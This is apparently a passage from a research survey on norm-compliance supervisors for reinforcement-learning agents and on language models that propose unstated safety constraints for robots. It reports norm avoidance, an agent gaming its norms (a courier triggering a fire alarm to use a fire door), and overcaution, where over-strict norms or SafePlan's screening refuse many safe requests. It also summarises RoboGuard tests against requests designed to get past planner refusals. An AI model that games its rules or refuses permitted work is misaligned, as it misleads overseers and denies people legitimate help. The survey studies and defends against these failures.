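The violation records and replays of the early vegetarian games revealed a different kind of failure, in which Pac-Man eats the blue ghost after a move that no norm forbids. This can happen when both enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The ghost is not yet scared when Pac-Man chooses its move, so the move is allowed, but Pac-Man then eats the pellet and the ghost in turn. The researchers then added a norm that keeps Pac-Man out of certain "danger" cells when a ghost is near.

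The last two rows of the table show the results of taking this idea further. The cautious norm base forbids the cells that contain power pellets. The over-cautious one forbids whole regions around them, including food that Pac-Man must eat to win. Winning is possible in the cautious version, but the learned policy does not account for the new norm. Pac-Man keeps heading for the power pellet, the supervisor blocks the move, and the second-best move may be to stand still until a ghost arrives. The courier could get stuck in the same way. If its planner ranks the route through the fire door first and the supervisor intervenes only at the door, the robot may wait there instead of taking the ramp.

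An exception caused a further problem in one variant, where the ban on eating ghosts lapsed for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had broken it. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the higher number of violations to the extra points, which affected learning so that Pac-Man was more often unable to avoid eating a ghost. They suggest withholding rewards that come from violations.

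### Training on violations

An agent that learns the norms during training can take them into account when planning. Neufeld has the theorem prover check each action in training and gives the agent a fixed penalty for each one the norms forbid. The agent estimates future penalties and future game score separately. One version finds the actions with the lowest expected penalties, then picks the one among them with the best expected score. The penalty's size doesn't matter in this version, because doubling every penalty leaves the ranking unchanged.

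Neufeld tested this in a 5-by-3 maze with one ghost, again over 1,000 games:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no supervisor | 68.5% | 441.7 | 851 |
| Ordinary training, with supervisor | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| Training on violations, no supervisor | 82.0% | 433.7 | 142 |
| Training on violations, with supervisor | 86.3% | 448.2 | 1 |

Combining the supervisor with training worked best. Neufeld compares the supervisor alone to a car that detects a private road only on reaching it and then has to turn back. Training lets the car choose another road from the start, and the supervisor catches violations that remain after training.

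In a larger maze, where the agent had to estimate its future penalties and score from a few features, the version that puts avoiding penalties first never left its starting position, because it could not violate any norm there. A version that uses a weighted sum of the two estimates did play. But when Neufeld gave it permission to eat blue ghosts, it did not act on it, because its features did not distinguish blue ghosts from orange ones. With separate features for the two colors, it ate about 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. The right exception can therefore be in a norm base and still have no effect on what an agent learns.

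### Weights and restraining bolts

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, built a supervisor for the same game with an answer set solver. A weak constraint is a condition that a solution may violate for a penalty. Each one has a weight and a level, and the solver minimizes the total weight of violations at the highest level first, then at each lower level in turn. In one of their examples, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to the hospital. The duty to help the child has the higher level, so she misses dinner. Weights can also express that several minor obligations together matter as much as one major one, which the first supervisor's count cannot do.

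Their encoding also separates exceptions from contrary-to-duty obligations, which come into force when someone breaks another norm. "If you break the vase, report it" does not make breaking the vase acceptable, even if the robot reports it. If an author encodes it as an exception, the original prohibition no longer applies to a robot that reports the damage. The first supervisor can handle such obligations too. Given a norm that Pac-Man must stand still if it eats a ghost, the supervisor recommended only standing still in a position where no move was compliant. Neufeld's training method handles these obligations less well, because it can give the same penalty to an action that makes amends and one that does not.

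In 1,000 vegan games, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts with the answer set supervisor, compared with 43 for the original, a difference that could easily be chance. The new supervisor was faster, averaging 6.7 seconds instead of 10.1. For the vegetarian game, Hatschka and colleagues compare their results with the original's early run of 100 games. The original's later run of 1,000 games gave nearly the same results as theirs. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their method is awkward for obligations to maintain a condition, such as keeping a child dry. The agent must avoid wetting the child and may also have to keep the child indoors before it rains. LTL expresses such a requirement easily, as in G intact.

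A restraining bolt is a separate component that enforces norms written in temporal logic by monitoring the agent's run and adjusting its rewards during training. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) changed the technique to penalize violations instead of rewarding compliance, and used it for exceptions, contrary-to-duty obligations and obligations with a temporal element. According to an article on AIhub, designers have to tune the penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a norm changes, with no guarantee that the best policy commits the fewest violations. A newer version treats each norm as a separate objective to address these problems. The original supervisor needs no retraining when the norm base changes, which is an advantage if people revise it often.

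### Pinocchio and the advisors

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), combines several of these ideas. Pinocchio stands for an agent that pursues reward, and Jiminy Cricket for the advisor that tells it which norms apply. In Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, the advisor consists of several "avatars", each representing a stakeholder such as the user, the manufacturer or the police.

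The avatars make arguments based on the current facts, and some arguments attack others. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments that stand defeat all its attackers. For the courier, "there is a fire" would attack the ban on opening the fire door. If another avatar argues that the fire is behind the door, that argument defeats the first one and restores the ban. As in Neufeld's method, the agent learns from the resulting violations as well as from its ordinary reward. Alcaraz tests the system on a simulated taxi, with norms such as a ban on speeding, and compares two ways of ranking the norms against the taxi's task.

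Writing all the exceptions by hand takes a lot of expert knowledge, so the second part of the pipeline is an algorithm, ARIA, that learns them from records of behavior. It looks for circumstances in which a norm does not apply and further circumstances in which it applies again, then presents them as a graph of arguments. Alcaraz compares ARIA's accuracy with that of a standard classifier on benchmark datasets and examines the explanations it produces. ARIA can find an exception that nobody wrote down, but it must be given the norm itself. The thesis reviews other methods for finding norms and leaves the choice to the user.

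While developing the system, Alcaraz noticed a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms instead of following them, as when the courier sets off the fire alarm so that it may use the fire door. Alcaraz tests countermeasures in small environments that vary in three respects: whether the agent or an outside event cancels the norm, whether the agent could reach its goal without breaking any norms, and whether a second goal would force it to cancel the norm anyway. The third matters because a courier with a legitimate reason to test the alarm should not be penalized for doing so.

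Alcaraz considers Neufeld's training method prone to norm avoidance because it imposes no penalty for breaking a prohibition that a stronger rule overrides. Neufeld argues that this is right for a parent who speeds to the hospital with a dying child, but it may be wrong for an agent that brought about the conflict itself. Alcaraz finds more careful norm-writing an implausible solution, because designers have repeatedly overlooked basic flaws such as integer overflows and biased data.

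### Whether the norm base can supply a missing norm

These logics supply norms that the task formula leaves out. F delivered contains nothing about the bar on the fire door, yet the four rules imply that the robot must not push it. Neufeld's small maze used a longer chain of inference, with a single obligation to be benevolent. Under two constitutive norms, eating a person is not benevolent and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Other constitutive norms connect eating with particular moves. From these, the theorem prover derives that Pac-Man must not move north when a scared ghost is there.

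But someone wrote every premise in that chain. The logic can prove an obligation only if some rule concludes it, so the supervisor will allow scratching the floor unless some rule leads to a ban on it. The same limit appeared in the power pellet accident, where the theorem prover worked correctly but people had to notice the accident and write the missing norm. Neufeld and colleagues mention automating such revisions as future work.

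Constitutive norms can make one prohibition cover many cases. If an author bans damaging office property and specifies that breaking, staining and scratching count as damage, the ban protects lamps and mirrors even if the author never thought of them. The author still has to think of the kinds of damage, and the robot has to be able to detect them.

One defense of norm bases is that they don't need to discover norms, because people write them once and reuse them. This reuse makes omissions easier to find and repair, but it doesn't by itself reduce their expected number. Suppose an office has 200 tasks and 30 norms that apply to all of them, and authors forget each norm with probability 0.05. If they write the norms into each task separately, the expected number of omissions is 200 × 30 × 0.05 = 300. With a shared norm base, they forget 1.5 norms on average, but each is missing from all 200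 tasks, so the expected number is still 300. However, adding a forgotten norm to the base repairs all 200 tasks at once, and a reviewer has to check 30 norms instead of 6,000 clauses. If the reviewer finds and adds half of the missing norms, the expected number of omissions falls to 150.

Reusing norms also spreads any mistakes in them. An over-cautious norm like the one that made Pac-Man lose every game would obstruct every task it applies to, although people would probably notice that sooner than a missing norm.

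Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reject the idea of building a particular community's norms into an AI, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. Whether a worker moving boxes may break a vase depends on the context. The boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, so that the vase doesn't matter, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. This objection is strongest against a fixed list for a whole society. An office that maintains a norm base for its own deliveries has a smaller task, and defeasible rules let it add the medical exception when someone thinks of it.

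The comparison with contracts is also limited, because a theorem prover can't supply a missing term as a judge can. When no statute or contract covers a dispute, the judge can decide what the parties owe each other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead want robots to predict which actions a community would punish or condemn, as a human worker does on seeing the vase. Such a robot would need to learn what people object to, including things that nobody has put in a norm base.

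## Language models that propose missing constraints

Large language models are an obvious way to get at objections that nobody has put in a norm base, because they learn from text in which people complain, give advice and explain what went wrong. Systems that use them for this usually work in four stages:

1. The software receives the task and a description of the scene, such as a map with labeled objects.
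2. A language model proposes constraints that the user did not state.
3. The same model or another program turns the proposals into formulas.
4. A checker compares each plan with the formulas, or a synthesis tool builds a plan that satisfies them.

For the courier, the input would be the formula F delivered and a map showing a vase in the corridor and a fire door at the end. The model might propose that the robot should not break the vase or block the door. These constraints would become the formulas G intact and G clear. Any guarantee from the fourth stage covers only the formulas produced by the third.

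### Translating and proposing

Some systems translate constraints that people state but don't propose new ones. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes one for robots that receive instructions such as "be quiet around the bed". A language model fills in a template with the type of constraint, the object, the distance to keep, and limits on driving and turning speed. If an instruction is ambiguous, the model should ask for clarification. The template has no field for sound, so "quiet" has to become "slow" or "not too close". A robot that plays a loud chime from the permitted distance would still comply. If nobody mentions the bed, the robot gets no constraint about it.

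Language models struggle even with constraints that are stated. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found that adding one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems consistently halved performance across four models, four formal languages and four datasets.

Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, combine translation with a search for what is missing. Their system translates "heat water, add tea, serve" into

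F heat_water ∧ F add_tea ∧ F serve,

which a robot could satisfy by serving first and heating the water afterward. A separate program checks the formula's syntax, but this formula is well formed. A language model then reviews the robot's plan a few steps at a time. In one plan that goes from preparing the cup to pouring the tea, it notices that nobody has added a tea bag and inserts the step. This correction goes into the plan and not into the formula, so another planner that receives only the formula won't benefit from it.

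### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks the plans that a language model makes for a robot. The designer first writes a few general rules, in effect a very short norm base. The main experiments use three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. A second language model, GPT-4o, proposes what these rules require in a particular building. It is never given the user's request, so a cleverly worded request can't influence the constraints directly.

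The model receives a map of regions and objects. It applies each rule to the map, reasoning step by step, and writes formulas such as G(not goto(construction_area)). RoboGuard joins the formulas with "and", translates the proposed plan into a sequence of propositions, and runs the sequence through an automaton. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out unchanged.

The stated aim is to follow the proposed plan as closely as safety permits, but the published algorithm returns either the whole plan or, if the plan fails, only the safety formula. A courier could satisfy a formula that only forbids places by standing still, so if its plan failed, it would need a new one to deliver anything.

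RoboGuard updates its constraints as the robot's map changes. In one test with a real robot, the robot was asked to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard generated a constraint that stopped it from driving to the person's location.

The simulated tests covered seven kinds of harm, including blocking an emergency exit. When requests were designed to get past the planner's own refusals, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that went ahead from 92.3% to 2.3%. The robot completed all the safe tasks with or without RoboGuard. In the office building, 4.3% of harmful requests succeeded when the model reasoned step by step, compared with 12.8% when it wrote the formulas directly.

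Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the plan RoboGuard returns always satisfies the generated formulas, whatever the planner proposed, so the failures came from the formulas. In some cases, the model had to infer that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

These results are good, but they come from deliberately harmful requests rather than honest requests that omit a constraint. None of the three rules concerns property, so the model is unlikely to write a clause about the courier's vase. The propositions also describe the robot's actions, such as driving to a region, so the model could forbid entering the corridor but could not require the vase to stay intact.

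The same choice of propositions makes one suggested formula too weak. For rules about obstruction, the model's instructions recommend clauses such as G(goto(a) → F not goto(a)). Read literally, this clause allows the robot to drive to a fire exit and stay there answering a question, because answering is not a "goto" action. To rule this out, the clause would need a proposition for the robot's location.

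### The cost of invented constraints

A model can also propose unnecessary constraints. RoboGuard instructs the model to propose as many constraints as safety requires, but not to be "too conservative". Its safe tasks mostly involved looking for or inspecting things, so an unnecessary constraint had few chances to interfere.

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2025) tested this more thoroughly in *SafePlan*. SafePlan first screens each request for conflicts with the law and social values, an organization's policies, and the needs of particular people. For example, it should flag "place this basketball on grandma's seat" because doing so could hurt someone. The screening permits requests by default.

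The researchers compared SafePlan with ordinary instructions on 127 safe and 494 unsafe requests, each with a description of the scene:

| Model | Safe requests accepted, without → with SafePlan | Unsafe requests accepted, without → with SafePlan |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% → 70.9% | 61.3% → 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% → 61.4% | 74.3% → 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% → 57.5% | 85.8% → 7.7% |

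Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe requests are. They make up four-fifths of the benchmark. Suppose an office robot receives 1,000 requests, of which ten are unsafe, and the error rates for Gemini 1.5 Pro stay the same. SafePlan would then block about five more unsafe requests than the model alone, but it would also refuse about 288 safe ones, so people would probably switch SafePlan off.

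For accepted requests, SafePlan proposes preconditions and postconditions for each action and invariants for the whole task. For example, the robot must be at an object's location with its gripper free before picking it up. The invariants include requirements that no object is lost or duplicated and that fixed objects stay where they are. Most of these are conditions for the plan to work, though the last resembles an inertia clause. A language model checks the robot's code against these conditions up to three times, but without full model checking, this doesn't prove that the code satisfies them.

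In a household simulator, this raised the success rate from 22% to between 84% and 95%. The test had only 18 tasks, all chosen because they had caused errors in earlier systems. Blocking faulty code also counted as a success, so SafePlan scored 100% on the tasks about objects missing from the scene while running at most 16% of the programs.

### Constraints from past runs

*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) derives constraints from an agent's past actions. One language model chooses actions, and another, the critic, reads completed runs and proposes LTL rules that require or forbid an action in certain conditions. In Minecraft, one such rule stops an agent that has a wooden pickaxe from making another.

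With the critic, the agent completed 72 of 100 simulated household tasks, up from 47. The critic worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds, so extra attempts may explain part of the gain. In Minecraft, the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%, and the agent needed about 36 actions to obtain a diamond instead of 46.

LogicGuard's critic learns from wasted steps and from error messages, such as the one produced by trying to soak a rag before turning on the tap. A broken vase would produce no error message unless someone had programmed one. The design therefore leaves safety rules to experts, while the critic proposes rules about performance, but the experiments used only the critic's rules.

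To correct rules that are too strict, the system also eventually deletes any rule that repeatedly blocks the agent. This is reasonable for a mistaken rule about pickaxes, but if applied to G intact, it would remove the vase's protection after the planner had tried the corridor often enough.

An earlier paper, *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020), uses human demonstrations instead of a language model. If a teacher always puts the dishes on a dinner table before the cutlery, the order could be a convention or a coincidence. The robot therefore keeps several candidate formulas, each with a probability of being the true specification.

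Suppose human couriers have always walked around the vase, and the robot assigns probability 0.6 to F delivered and 0.4 to F delivered ∧ G intact. A run scores 1 for each formula it satisfies and −1 for each it violates. Shah and colleagues describe four ways to combine the scores:

| Criterion | Formulas that count | Corridor, vase broken | Detour, vase intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Only the most probable | 1 | 1 |
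| Maximum coverage | All, equally | 0 | 2 |
| Minimum regret | All, weighted by probability | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chance constrained, with a failure limit of 0.5 | The most probable, until they total at least 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under maximum coverage and minimum regret, the robot protects the vase even though it gives the constraint less than a 50% probability. It would do so even if the detour were slightly less likely to result in delivery. If the detour failed 3% of the time, its expected score under minimum regret would still be 0.94. A designer could treat a language model's proposals the same way, giving doubtful ones a low probability instead of accepting or rejecting them outright. However, PUnS assumes a known, finite set of propositions.

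### Choosing from a library of rules

*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a library of safety rules in ordinary language, called the Constraint Space. A small trained model selects the rules that apply to a given task and scene. The researchers tested it on 150 new combinations of tasks and tabletop scenes. For each combination, people had marked which of the library's 93 rules applied.

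The selector found 37.5% of the applicable rules (its recall), and 40.2% of the rules it selected were applicable (its precision). It selected exactly the right set in four of the 150 cases. Choosing the same number of rules by similarity of meaning found only 24.3% of the applicable ones. The improvement is useful because a rule can be similar to a task without applying to it, but the selector still missed most of the applicable rules, even though the list it chose from already contained them.

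A larger model, the Safety Inspector, examines each plan and can add rules to the list, including new ones. If a plan fails, the planner tries again with the corrected list, and after three failures the robot calls for human help. In 30 new scenes, three versions of the Inspector recovered about 98% of the relevant rules missing from their input. This figure does not penalize irrelevant additions, so an Inspector that listed every possible rule would score 100%. When the Inspector correctly rejected a plan, its full correction matched the expected one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the version.

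Wu and colleagues also ran the system through 50 scenes in groups of ten, updating it after each group. People judged 30%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 50% of the final plans in successive groups to be safe and complete. With ten scenes in each group, these results show no clear trend.

The system does not verify plans formally, and some of its safety measures change things the user didn't mention. When asked to put a roll of tape on a shelf, the robot first moves a nearby pair of scissors into a brush pot. This may prevent an accident, but someone who needs the scissors later may not know where they are.

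### Finding gaps and forks

Language models can also look for omissions in a specification before anyone builds a system from it. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this for 5G mobile networks. The 5G standards define message formats precisely but describe in prose how equipment should respond.

For a reachable state s and a message m that can arrive in it, let Δ(s, m) be the set of next states that the standard allows. If the set has exactly one member, the case is well specified. Otherwise it is one of two kinds of omission:

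- A *gap* has no members, because no rule applies. Someone has to write one.
- A *fork* has two or more, because the text applies but allows several outcomes. Someone has to narrow the text or make the choice explicit.

One gap is that the standard has no rule for when a command to end some of a phone's data sessions lists one that is no longer active. One implementation skips the inactive session and ends the others. Another rejects the command and disconnects the phone entirely.

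Omitted constraints are hard to find because they leave no suspicious word or contradiction in the text. When Dang and colleagues asked models to list omissions, the models tended to give the same answer, that an optional field might be missing. Their tool, SpecLens, instead prompts models with narrow questions about one procedure at a time, such as when a step applies, what it changes, and whether it must eventually happen. An ordinary program then checks whether the possible readings would lead to different behavior.

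In the main test, SpecLens made 197 proposals. Code review or both experts supported 185 of them. Both experts accepted 145, of which 105 were forks and 40 were gaps. In a wider set of findings from three models, 60 caused real differences between two independent implementations.

The narrow questions were still necessary with stronger models. Two frontier models, working on whole standards with their own methods, produced 530 findings, of which 244 were genuine. In another 185, the models misclassified freedom that the standard deliberately allows as an omission.

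In this terminology, every fact that the formula F delivered leaves open is a fork, and the author is happy to leave most of them open. The SpecLens results suggest asking a model about each fact separately instead of asking what is missing. The courier task would take 19 questions, such as "does it matter whether the vase stays intact?", and a person could answer the doubtful ones. The model would also have to suggest new propositions for harms like scratches on the floor, and the robot would need sensors to detect them.

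LogicGuard shows that the available propositions can limit the critic even when the robot senses everything relevant. Its most common failure in the household tasks came from propositions that were not expressive enough. To require one plate in each of four boxes, the critic had to account for 24 acceptable arrangements of individual plates. A proposition such as "every box has a plate" would have made the formula much shorter.

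### Measuring what the models miss

Dang and colleagues don't report recall for SpecLens, because nobody has a complete list of the cases that the standards leave open. The same difficulty applies to people's wishes. If a model proposes ten constraints and the courier's owner accepts eight, the precision is 80%. If the owner wanted ten constraints in total, the recall is also 80%, but if they wanted 80, it is 10%. Asking the owner for the full list doesn't help much, because the model is used to find the conditions they forget.

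Benchmarks therefore measure recall against a list that someone has agreed on. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, wrote 205 scenarios with hidden requirements for a phone assistant. For example, "delete old documents to free up space" implicitly excludes active projects and files without backups. The list came from several steps:

1. A language model writes a scenario and revises it until another model fails.
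2. A human author refines it.
3. Two experts check that an agent could discover the requirements, that people in general would share them, and that each has a clear test.
4. The experts and author must agree unanimously, and at least one leading model must fail the scenario while at least one passes it completely.

The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. The procedure removes scenarios that every leading model passes, so this figure does not estimate how often the model would fail in ordinary use. The procedure also removes scenarios that none of the leading models passes, which helps to exclude unfair tricks but may exclude the requirements that current models are least able to recognize. The agreement rule also removes individual preferences, such as one owner's attachment to an ugly vase.

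Many robotics benchmarks don't test for unstated requirements. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) points out that these benchmarks usually count a task as successful as soon as the goal condition holds in a single state, so an agent can pass while a tap is running or a cabinet it opened is still open. The paper proposes deriving tasks from people's needs, which include obligations like turning off the tap and closing the cabinet.

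Researchers could estimate the number of missing constraints by comparing two models' findings, as biologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one model finds 20 valid constraints and another finds 15, with ten in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the models find constraints independently. If they were trained on similar text, they will tend to miss the same ones, and the true total will be higher. In the 5G study, at most 54% of the omissions turned up in the results of two or more of the three models, so running several would have found more than running any one.

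### How much common sense the models supply

Language models can now supply much of the common sense that specification authors had to write out because of the frame problem. They can add that making tea requires a tea bag, and they can turn "do not harm anyone" into clauses about particular rooms and objects. Earlier remedies could not produce a constraint that was missing from both the rules and the records of past behavior.

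Language models may be worse at proposing constraints that people rarely write about. People are more likely to report that a courier broke a vase than that a courier walked around one, and they write warnings about stoves and medicines much more often than instructions not to move a colleague's scissors. If this affects the models, they should recognize familiar hazards better than small courtesies. None of these studies tests that prediction directly.

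Gaps in the training data don't explain all the omissions. Plenty of text mentions hammers as weapons, yet RoboGuard's model sometimes failed to treat one as a weapon. It also did better when it reasoned step by step, even though this gave it no new information about the world. In *SPOC* (2026), a benchmark for safe household planning, GPT-5 mini scored 24% on compliance when the safety constraints were explicit and 0% when they were implicit. A model with this pattern of results may have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it unless the constraint is stated. Better questions and newer models can reduce this kind of failure.

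Language models can't supply facts specific to one office. The courier's model can't infer from general text that the files in the archive are confidential, or that the vase belonged to the receptionist's grandmother, so someone has to tell it or it has to ask.
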